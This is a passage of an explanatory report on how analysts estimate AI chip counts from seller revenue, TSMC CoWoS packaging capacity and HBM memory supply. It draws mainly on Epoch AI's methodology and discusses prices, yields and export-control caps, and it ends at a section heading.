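# Shared assumptions in AI chip counts based on revenue, packaging capacity and memory supply

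## What do the three ways of counting AI chips measure?

AI chips, also known as accelerators, are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller, and AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design their own. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of AI chip sales, notes that companies do not disclose exact numbers of chips for most models and periods. They report revenue instead. Nvidia, for example, reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Companies occasionally give a round total, as Amazon did in February 2026 when it put its Trainium2 chips at 1.4 million. Outsiders have to estimate the rest, and they do so in three main ways: from the sellers' revenue, from the capacity of the plants that assemble the chips, or from the supply of the special memory that the chips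 need.

Such estimates matter in practice because of export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US Commerce Department reviews licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an applicant must state how many units of the chip it has shipped in the United States. It must also certify that the processing performance it exports to China and Macau stays below 50 per cent of the performance it ships to US customers. Exporters may measure the 50 per cent in units or in total performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

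An exporter knows its own shipments, but everyone else has to estimate the cap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, one of the models the rule covers. It assumed that 85 per cent went to US customers and calculated a ceiling of 850,000 chips for China. An error of 10 per cent in the two million would shift that ceiling by 85,000 chips. Licence records do not remove the uncertainty either. Records released by a House committee in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". An international agreement that capped computing power would also need a count, probably one that did not depend on sellers' own reports.

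### From wafer to sale

Nvidia's B300 made up most of the company's AI chip sales by late 2025. Its production begins with a logic wafer, a 12-inch silicon disc on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each wafer holds dozens of separate pieces, called dies. Some dies have defects, and large dies are more likely to have them than small ones. The share of dies that work is the die yield, which Epoch AI estimates at 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes.

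A single die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, as Epoch AI explains in a report on Huawei, so a bigger processor has to combine several. The B300 has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by piling memory dies on top of one another. HBM feeds data to the logic dies through thousands of very short, densely packed wires that are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. The logic dies and the memory therefore sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon that contains copper wiring and does no computing.

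TSMC assembles these parts using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to a video in Nvidia's October 2025 keynote, which Investing.com transcribed as *NVIDIA at GTC October*, 32 logic dies and 128 HBM stacks go onto one interposer wafer for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. Each package has two dies and eight stacks, so one wafer makes 16 packages. A package is the complete device that a customer would recognise as a chip, and "AI chip" here always means one package.

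Assembly sometimes fails, and the working dies and memory in a failed package are scrapped with it. The packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. Epoch AI gives a yield of 95 to 99 per cent for CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, and assumes a somewhat lower one for CoWoS-L, the newer version that Nvidia uses for Blackwell. Working packages go through final assembly and testing, then into stock. Nvidia records revenue when they go to a customer.

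Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer left the factory about 10 weeks before the sale (range 8 to 14) and that the chip entered CoWoS packaging about 8 weeks before the sale (range 6 to 10). The delay between either step and the sale is the manufacturing lag. None of the companies publishes it, and the figures are rough. Epoch AI's FAQ for the same dataset gives 12 weeks for logic rather than 10.

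Each of the three methods measures a different point on this path. A revenue count is based on sales, a packaging count on CoWoS capacity, and a memory count on the supply of HBM. The supply of a component or process is a good guide to the number of AI chips when those chips use nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity and about 90 per cent of the HBM market. They used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, and Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four companies together, so a count of logic wafers would show little about AI.

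### The three formulas

The revenue count is a division:

N = R / P

N is the number of chips, R is the seller's revenue from them over some period, and P is the average selling price, meaning the seller's revenue per chip averaged over customers and models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said that the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell, brought in $100 billion from 4 million chips outside China, or $25,000 per chip. Google buys its chips, the TPUs, from the chip company Broadcom, so for TPUs R is what Google pays Broadcom.

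Usually a company sells several models at once and does not report how much each brought in. The analyst then needs a product mix, the share of each model in the period's sales. If model i accounts for a share w of the revenue and sells at price p, the count becomes a sum over the models:

N = Σ (wᵢ × R / pᵢ)

The mix of chips sold can greatly change the count. Epoch AI uses a 2025 price of about $11,400 for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and derives a range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300, the B300 in its usual server form. A billion dollars of revenue therefore equals about 88,000 H20s, or about 23,000 GB300s at $43,000 each.

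The packaging count multiplies:

N = W × k × y

Here W is the number of CoWoS wafers processed for the designer, k the number of packages that fit on one wafer, and y the packaging yield. A larger interposer lowers k, so a count for a designer with several products again requires knowing which products the wafers were used for. Epoch AI uses this relation in reverse, to calculate how many wafers a given number of chips required.

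The memory count is:

N = M × y / m

M is the memory available to the designer in gigabytes, m is the memory in one chip, and y is again the packaging yield, included because memory in a failed package is lost. Published figures for HBM supply tend to be in dollars. Epoch AI, for example, uses a total of $35 billion for 2025. Such a figure has to be divided by a price per gigabyte to find M, so the method depends on a price even though it appears to use only physical quantities.

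Suppose a designer makes and sells a million B300s at $43,000 each, for revenue of $43 billion. If a CoWoS wafer holds 16 packages and 90 per cent of them are usable (a round figure for illustration), TSMC has to process about 69,400 wafers. Each chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so at the same yield, making a million requires 320 million gigabytes. Putting any of these three totals into its formula gives a million chips. An outsider doesn't know any of the totals for certain, and also has to estimate most of the other inputs.

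The memory method is especially useful for Huawei, which has less access to foreign HBM than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support. HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC could support about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips, smuggled HBM another 80,000, and the remaining stock of earlier foreign HBM 430,000 of the older 910C. The other 750,000 chips in the total of 1.5 million are 950PRs, which probably use a cheaper kind of memory, so a count based on HBM alone would miss half of the estimated total.

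### Sale, assembly and memory supply

The three methods count different events, so even with perfect data they would give different numbers for the same quarter. If a company's output grows by 20 per cent a quarter, as Nvidia's total revenue did in the quarter to October 2026, and its chips enter packaging eight weeks before they are sold, the packages started in any quarter outnumber the chips sold in it by about 12 per cent. The gap remains over a full year as long as the growth continues. If the two counts matched with no correction for the lag, at least one would be wrong.

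Epoch AI corrects for this by assigning two-thirds of the packaging and memory used in each quarter's sales to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of the sale. A smaller mismatch arises because companies' financial quarters differ from calendar quarters. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and Broadcom's around the start of November, so the analyst also has to spread their reported figures over calendar quarters.

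Inventory is harder to correct for, because chips can sit in a warehouse much longer than eight weeks. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at cost. Raw materials made up $3.8 billion, which Epoch AI thinks includes a good deal of HBM bought ahead of need. Half-finished and finished products made up $8.8 billion each. The table shows which counts would include each stage.

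| Stage | Revenue count | Packaging count | Memory count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM in the designer's store, not yet attached | no | no | yes |
| Logic dies waiting for packaging | no | no | no |
| Chip in the CoWoS line | no | yes | yes |
| Finished chip in stock | no | yes | yes |
| Finished chip that export rules block from sale | no | yes | yes |
| Chip sold | yes | yes | yes |

The middle rows cover large numbers of chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, around 16 per cent of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates the company sold that year. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI estimates that this sum represents 600,000 to 700,000 chips, all of which had used packaging capacity and memory without producing revenue. Comparing a revenue count with a physical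 count requires adding unsold chips to the first or subtracting them from the second, and the size of that adjustment is itself an estimate.

### Dies and packages

A simpler trap lies in the word "chip", which people use both for a single die and for a whole package. In March 2025 Nvidia began to count dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, described the result with some exasperation: a planned server rack with 72 packages was to carry the name NVL144, after its 144 logic dies. By the same rule, they joked, AMD could advertise eight of its MI300X packages as a 64-GPU system, since each has eight compute dies inside. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is Nvidia's and AMD's usual name for their AI chips.)

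That October Huang announced that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells, then added that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package". Epoch AI therefore reads the 6 million as dies, which makes 3 million AI chips. A report in the trade magazine CRN, *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), repeated "six million Blackwell GPUs" without mentioning dies. It also gave Huang's figure of 4 million for Hopper, which it misprinted as four billion. A Hopper chip has only one logic die, so Blackwell was still behind in packages, at 3 million to Hopper's 4 million, even though the totals as announced suggest it had already overtaken Hopper.

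In January 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported. The older die counts are still in use, however. Huang's October forecast of $500 billion from 20 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin, works out at $25,000 per die, or $50,000 per package. An analyst who divided the $500 billion by a price per package and compared the result with the 20 million would find a twofold gap due only to the difference in units.

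The three counts can be compared once their units, dates and inventories match, and people who compare them tend to find close agreement reassuring. Epoch AI writes that "strong convergence across independently derived estimates increases confidence in the results". That confidence depends on the estimates being independent. One method starts from company accounts, another from a packaging line and the third from the memory market, but somebody has to assign a value to every symbol in the formulas, and packaging yield appears in two of the formulas. If the other values also come from the same few assumptions and the same few analysts, it is unclear how much the agreement of the three counts proves.

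## What does a count based on revenue assume?

Nvidia publishes a figure close to the revenue that a count needs. No large seller publishes its prices, which vary with the customer, the year and the size of the order, so most of the guesswork is in estimating the price. To estimate Nvidia's prices, Epoch AI collects reports of what customers pay. For Google's TPUs, it estimates what a chip costs to make and adds a profit margin. A count based on revenue can therefore also depend on wafer prices, yields and memory prices.

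### Nvidia's revenue and product mix

The Nvidia model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales dataset starts from Nvidia's quarterly accounts. These split data-centre revenue into Compute, which includes the AI chips, and Networking, which covers the switches, cables and other parts that connect them. From February to October 2025, Compute brought in $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion total. Compute also includes software and Nvidia's cloud service. Those two earned about $2 billion of Compute's roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent of Compute as hardware. Choosing a different figure within that range changes the count by a few per cent at most.

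Dividing the money among chip models is harder, because Nvidia's executives give only partial figures when they present results. Blackwell earned $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue, and made up nearly 70 per cent of Compute revenue in the following quarter. By the quarter that ended in October, two-thirds of Blackwell revenue came from the B300, and most of the rest came from the B200, which the B300 was replacing.

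Epoch AI makes simplifying assumptions where Nvidia gives no figure. It groups the H200 with the H100, an earlier Hopper chip with less memory, because Nvidia never separated their sales. It also assumes zero sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, so any L40 revenue is counted as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. If that forecast was right, the model overcounts H100s by roughly 65,000 to 100,000, in a total of about 890,000 for the year.

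For example, in the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, which was about 13 per cent of Compute revenue, so Compute revenue was about $35 billion. Blackwell made up 70 per cent of that, a little under $25 billion, or $24 billion after a 3 per cent deduction for software and cloud. At $37,000 each, that makes about 650,000 chips. Epoch AI's full price range of $33,000 to $42,000 gives between 570,000 and 730,000 chips, so most of the uncertainty in this quarter comes from the price.

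### What customers pay Nvidia

The table gives the price ranges that Epoch AI uses. The GB200 is the B200 in its usual server form.

| Chip | Price range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Press and analyst reports from a time of shortage |
| H100/H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Reports of lower prices, raised to allow for server sales |
| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Server prices and Huang's totals for Hopper |
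| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, reduced for networking and other parts |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 price plus 10 to 20 per cent |

The best evidence is for Hopper, where Huang's totals imply $25,000 per chip, though both totals look rounded. In 2024 CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, while the *Financial Times* quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis at $20,000 to $23,000 after price cuts. Epoch AI's ranges lean towards the higher reports, partly because it raised its price estimates slightly. According to its *Changelog*, it did so when a corrected version of its model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed.

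The other reason for the higher ranges is that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. A server also contains parts such as ordinary processors, a chassis and power supplies, and some of the money for these is counted in Compute revenue. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s costs about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. If Nvidia sold only complete servers and an analyst divided the revenue by the price of a bare chip, the count could be up to 38 per cent too high.

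The real error is smaller, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro buy chips from Nvidia and build most of the servers themselves. According to a 2023 article, Nvidia's own H100 servers made up 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue, so parts other than chips would account for less than 10 per cent. Nvidia also counts networking parts inside a server as Networking revenue rather than Compute revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges in the hope of covering the difference, rather than modelling the server market.

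Blackwell makes the problem worse because most customers buy it in racks of 72 chips. Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. According to Tom's Hardware, he then clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. Estimates of the rack price also differ. SemiAnalysis put a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while analysts at the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip.

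Neither figure can be used directly in the formula, because part of the rack price is Networking revenue and other companies supply some of the components. Networking made up 18 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of the Blackwell ramp, and Epoch AI treats this as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack. Deducting the full 18 per cent leaves $36,000 to $40,000 from the SemiAnalysis figures and just under $30,000 from the HSBC figure. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". With the full deduction, the HSBC figure is below even the wider range.

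### Memory and margin in Nvidia's prices

Factory costs enter the Nvidia model through the GB300. Epoch AI had fewer reports of its price than of the GB200's, so it asked how much more the newer chip should cost. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more HBM than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,500. Epoch AI then assumes that Nvidia earns the same gross margin on this memory as on its products in general, about 75 per cent. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so:

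price = cost / (1 − margin)

Dividing $1,500 by 0.25 gives a price increase of $6,000, which Epoch AI treats as roughly 20 per cent. The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, at a cost of about $1,000, so the same calculation gives a price increase of about $4,000.

The result depends heavily on the margin. SemiAnalysis once estimated that Nvidia's gross margin on the H100 exceeded 85 per cent. At 85 per cent, the B300's extra memory would add $10,000 to its price instead of $6,000. Nvidia also probably doesn't set prices this way, since a seller in a shortage can charge what buyers will pay. In 2024 SemiAnalysis listed the same $24,000 price for the H100 and the H200, which is hard to reconcile with a memory premium of $4,000, although Epoch AI suspects the prices were rounded.

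Rack prices also support the GB300 range. HSBC's price for a GB300 rack was about 15 per cent above its price for a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, 10 to 20 per cent more than SemiAnalysis thought smaller cloud companies paid for a GB200 rack. Epoch AI applied a premium of 10 to 20 per cent to its GB200 range, which is more uncertain than the premium itself. It could have chosen the same premium from the rack prices without considering memory.

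Epoch AI also estimated a complete bill of materials for the B200 in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. HBM is the largest item at $2,900, followed by packaging at $1,100 and the two logic dies at $900. Failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each good one. Power delivery parts, the circuit board and testing make up the rest.

Each item needs assumptions about manufacturing. For the logic dies, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield of 40 to 70 per cent, with 60 per cent most likely. It assumes that HBM costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte and that packaging yield is between 65 and 95 per cent, so its estimate of the cost of failures ranges from $420 to $1,700.

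Epoch AI had no price for packaging one B200, so it started from TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging. It estimated how much of this came from CoWoS, then Nvidia's share of CoWoS revenue, using reports that Nvidia had 63 to 70 per cent of capacity. It divided the result by an assumed 4.5 million to 5.0 million Blackwell chips. The cost per chip therefore depends on an assumed number of chips, which is what a revenue count is meant to estimate. This circularity has little effect, because a 10 per cent error in the assumed number would change the packaging cost by about $110, less than 2 per cent of the chip's total cost.

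With a gross margin of 75 to 80 per cent, a cost of $6,400 implies a price of about $25,000 to $32,000, well below the GB200 range. An analyst who used the middle of the cost-based range, $28,500, instead of $37,000 would count 30 per cent more Blackwells from the same revenue. Epoch AI considers the cost-based price less credible than reported ones, mainly because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on this chip. Nvidia's margin is probably lower on complete racks than on the chips inside them, so even an accurate company-wide margin could be wrong for the B200.

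### Google's TPUs

Google does not sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, and there are few reports of what it pays Broadcom for them, so Epoch AI has to estimate both the revenue and the price per chip.

To estimate Google's spending, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which also includes networking chips. Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI processors (XPUs) make up about 65 to 70 per cent of that revenue, which comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion for Broadcom's 2024 financial year. Meta, the other main customer at the time, disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom, and Epoch AI assigned most of the rest to Google. Meta published the figure only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated Google's spending at about $12 billion, based on growth in Google's capital spending and analysts' estimates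 that Google accounted for around 90 per cent of XPU revenue.

The price starts from the factory. Epoch AI adds up four costs:

- logic dies, from the price of a wafer, the size of the die and the die yield;
- HBM, from the chip's memory capacity and the price per gigabyte;
- packaging, from TSMC's packaging revenue and reports of how it allocates CoWoS capacity;
- power delivery parts, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

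For the v7, which Google also calls Ironwood, these come to $4,600 to $5,500. Memory is probably more than half of that. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists the v7 with 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, the same amount and type as a B200. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost $2,880.

Epoch AI then adds Broadcom's gross margin, which it estimates at 50 to 65 per cent, based mostly on remarks to investors. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75 per cent. In 2025 Broadcom said that they earned less. The bank UBS estimated 55 per cent, and when a caller suggested 45 to 50 per cent in 2026, Tan firmly disagreed. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 per cent margin and about $14,300 at 65 per cent. Epoch AI's median price is $12,000 for the v7 and $4,100 for the v6e,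 a cheaper model.

Some outside reports support these prices. A semiconductor research firm estimated $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch AI's medians. For the v7, *The Information* reported $12,000 and one analyst estimated $13,000, but the same research firm estimated only $8,000. Agreement with these figures is reassuring if they come from contracts or from people who have seen those contracts, but an analyst who built another bill of materials from the same wafer and memory prices would get a similar answer even if it was wrong.

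Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a related dataset, on chip components, includes an example that readers can follow from spending to units. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the three months to early May 2026. The last row below is a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation, using its median prices and its estimated mix of chip models for early 2026.

| Step | Figure used | Result |
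|---|---|---|
| Start with AI chip revenue | Broadcom's forecast | $10.70 billion |
| Remove networking chips | 40 per cent, from Broadcom's executives | $6.42 billion |
| Keep Google's share | 85 per cent, estimated | $5.46 billion |
| Divide by the average price | $9,630, if 70 per cent of the chips are v7s and 30 per cent v6es | 567,000 chips |

Epoch AI's own estimate is 441,000 chips (90 per cent range: 261,000 to 628,000), of which 310,000 are v7s. It covers January to March, a month earlier than Broadcom's quarter, which explains some of the gap because Broadcom's sales were growing quickly. The rest is probably because Epoch AI's simulation, which draws prices and product shares from ranges, produced a higher average price than the medians suggest. If the $8,000 estimate for the v7 were right, the simplified calculation would give about 40 per cent more chips.

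The mix of models is also a weak point. A billion dollars buys about 244,000 v6es or 83,000 v7s, and Google does not publish how many of each it orders. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts, which have led it to revise its estimates before. In January 2026 it moved several TPU generations to different dates and lowered the top of its margin range for recent years from 70 to 65 per cent. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5 per cent, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 per cent.

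Google's spending has since become harder to isolate. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended in early August 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported Tan as saying that shipments of TPUs to Google, TPUs for Anthropic, and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing. Google's share of the custom-chip revenue may therefore be falling, but the count still has to include TPUs for Anthropic. If TPUs made up 75 per cent of that revenue instead of 85, the count would fall by 12 per cent.

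Outside customers also create a second price for the same chip. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to several companies, and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. A customer that buys through Google would normally pay more than Google pays Broadcom. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it will adjust its TPU prices to reflect what all customers pay. That makes sense for estimating how much the world spends on chips. But a chip count has to use the price that matches the revenue, so an analyst who divides Broadcom's revenue by the higher price Google charges will count too few chips.

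New chips add to the difficulty because a cost model needs the die size, memory capacity and yield of each one to price it. During the same quarter, Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i and started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments at roughly 800,000, about 65 per cent more than in the second quarter. Their total computing power doubled because Google was moving to more powerful chips. Epoch AI updated the full sales dataset again on November 24.

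### AMD

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips and EPYC server processors as a single data-centre figure. It disclosed that Instinct earned more than $5 billion of about $12.6 billion in data-centre revenue in 2024, and that the MI300 chips earned more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For other quarters, Epoch AI estimates the AI share from product launches, export restrictions and executives' comments. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimated that AI chips made up 25 to 40 per cent of the $3.24 billion total, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

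The prices come mostly from analysts and the press. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, $10,000 to $20,000 for the MI325X and $22,000 to $25,000 for the MI350X. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for the MI300X. Epoch AI worked out a price of $6,000 to $7,500 for the MI300A from the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer and the number of chips in it. Using these prices doesn't require assumptions about die yield or memory prices, but the uncertainties in price and revenue multiply. If AMD had sold only MI325Xs in the second quarter of 2025, the price and revenue ranges would give a count between 40,000 and 130,000 chips.

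### How far prices can move

Analysts often have to apply a price from one period to revenue from another. The resulting error can rarely be checked, but the Chinese chip designer Cambricon publishes the number of units it sells. Epoch AI excludes Cambricon's small embedded chips and estimates that the company sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2025 for 6.48 billion yuan, or 58,760 yuan each. The average in 2024 was 46,560 yuan. Epoch AI suggests that an early discount for the largest customer, probably ByteDance, lowered it. Applying the 2024 price to the 2025 revenue would give about 139,000 chips, 26 per cent too many.

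Nvidia's product mix is changing too. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecast that Blackwell would make up more than 70 per cent of high-end shipments in 2026, Rubin 22 per cent and Hopper 7 per cent. Analysts are most tempted to calculate a price from the chip's memory and profit margins when a generation is new and few prices have been reported, as Epoch AI partly did for the GB300.

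Hopper is the only large case here in which the seller has supplied both the revenue and the number of chips. Blackwell and AMD counts depend on second-hand reports of prices. The Blackwell count also requires large adjustments for servers, and the AMD count relies on an estimated share of revenue. Manufacturing costs provide supporting evidence for Blackwell prices, but Epoch AI could remove them without changing its ranges much. For TPUs, however, Epoch AI calculates prices by adding a margin to modelled manufacturing costs and checks them against a few outside reports, so an error in die yield, memory prices or packaging costs directly affects the count based on revenue.

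## What does a count based on packaging capacity assume?

Prices are the hardest part of a revenue count to estimate, and a packaging count does without them. An analyst starts from TSMC's CoWoS lines and works out how many chips they could have produced. TSMC publishes neither the capacity of those lines nor each customer's share of it, so both have to come from elsewhere. The full formula has five inputs:

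N = C × u × s × k × y

C is the number of wafers the lines could process over a period, u is utilisation (the share of that capacity in use), and s is the designer's share of the wafers processed. Their product is W, the number of wafers processed for that designer. As before, k is the number of packages per wafer and y is the packaging yield.

### Monthly capacity

Analysts usually quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month at the end of a year. Epoch AI uses 35,000 to 40,000 for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. Its main source for both ranges is *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Daniel Nenni posted at the end of 2024 on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum where he is an administrator. The post was a copy of an issue of the newsletter SEMI VISION, which did not explain how it arrived at the figures. The 2025 figure was still a forecast at the time.

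Other reports support both figures, though they may not be independent evidence. In October 2024 TechPowerUp gave the same range for 2024, citing supply-chain sources of the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ. Chen and Chen's *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* (August 2025) repeated the range for 2025 and attributed it to "previous estimates". Better evidence came in July 2026, when companies that sell packaging machines to TSMC put the 2025 figure at 70,000, based on information from TSMC. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported this, and the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 relayed it in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

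Forecasts for 2026 have varied much more, partly because forecasters worked in different ways. TechSpot repeated a figure from a report on TSMC's plans with its equipment suppliers. DIGITIMES linked its June 2025 forecast to slower growth in Nvidia's shipments. TrendForce (2026), a research firm, quoted a newspaper that had cited unnamed institutional investors. Mizuho Securities raised its forecast because it expected more demand for server processors, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). The latest figure in the table, from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), is also an estimate.

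| Date of forecast | Wafers per month in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 140,000–150,000 | TechSpot |
| End of 2024 | 90,000–110,000 | Nenni |
| June 2025 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES |
| August 2025 | about 100,000 | Chen and Chen |
| June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| July 2026 | 140,000, up from 120,000 | TechNews |
| July 2026 | more than 130,000 | 东方财富网 |
| September 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

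The newest forecasts for the end of 2026 are therefore close to 130,000 wafers a month, well above the 90,000 to 110,000 that Epoch AI's methodology still lists. Even the recent reports are loosely sourced. The equipment makers expected about 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed a similar number to "market chatter".

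Equipment orders are a reasonable guide to capacity, because TSMC needs machines to expand and they take at least seven to nine months to arrive. But TSMC can also convert old lines. According to Chen and Chen, during the first surge in AI demand TSMC converted a line used for InFO, another packaging process, because the two processes share some equipment. It ordered few new machines at first because it was unsure the demand would last. An analyst who counted only those orders would have underestimated the expansion.

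Epoch AI also assumes that capacity grows in a straight line between year-ends, and adds up the months to get a total for the year. The midpoints of the year-end ranges are 37,500 wafers a month at the start of 2025 and 70,000 at the end, which gives an average of 53,750 a month and a total of 645,000 for the year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI moved the period back eight weeks to match chips sold in 2025, and got 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

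The straight line is a guess about when new machines started work. If capacity had stayed at 37,500 wafers a month until the end of June and then climbed steadily to 70,000, the 2025 total would have been about 548,000 wafers, 15 per cent lower. The choice of year-end figure changes the 2026 total by about as much. Growth from 70,000 to 100,000 a month gives 1.02 million wafers for the year, while growth to 130,000 gives 1.2 million, 18 per cent more.

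### Why capacity is not output

Capacity figures give the number of wafers that packaging lines could start, or sometimes only the number that a building would have room to process if it were fully equipped. In 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan with enough cleanroom space for perhaps a million wafers a year. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) pointed out that the space was far from fully equipped and that CoWoS would share it with other processes.

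Installed machines can also stand idle. Chen and Chen reported that TSMC was using only 60 per cent of its CoWoS capacity in the summer of 2025. Industry insiders suggested that TSMC had expanded faster than demand, or that Nvidia and other customers had temporarily cut their orders. If capacity grew linearly between the year-ends, it was about 173,000 wafers in the third quarter, and 60 per cent of that would be 104,000. But Epoch AI estimates that the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon alone used about 149,000 wafers that quarter, or 86 per cent of capacity.

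Those figures cannot both be right for the whole quarter. The 60 per cent might describe a brief dip or only some of the lines. Epoch AI mentions reports that CoWoS-S stocks built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for Blackwell, remained scarce. Spare capacity in one process doesn't immediately help a customer who needs the other. Huang has said Nvidia would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

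A shortage of memory can also hold back packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in the fourth quarter of 2025 the four designers used 97 per cent of the world's HBM but only 84 per cent of CoWoS capacity. The other 16 per cent could have been idle, could have served customers outside Epoch AI's model, or could be an error in the model, so Epoch AI advises against reading it as a precise estimate of unused capacity. For the first quarter of 2025, by contrast, the estimated use of CoWoS capacity is 99 per cent, and in many runs of the simulation the four designers used more wafers than TSMC could process.

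The assumption that the lines are nearly full is safer for 2026. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In November DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) described the lines as fully loaded. TSMC was giving priority to AI chips, so makers of server processors were turning to other packaging companies.

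Companies other than TSMC also package AI chips. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, of which TSMC would package 85.8 per cent. A count based on TSMC's lines would miss the remaining 3.7 million. Some published totals do include other companies' capacity. TrendForce's source expected nearly 200,000 wafers a month in 2026 for the whole industry. An analyst who applied Nvidia's share of TSMC's lines to that total, instead of to TSMC's 130,000, would overcount by about half.

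### Which customers use the wafers

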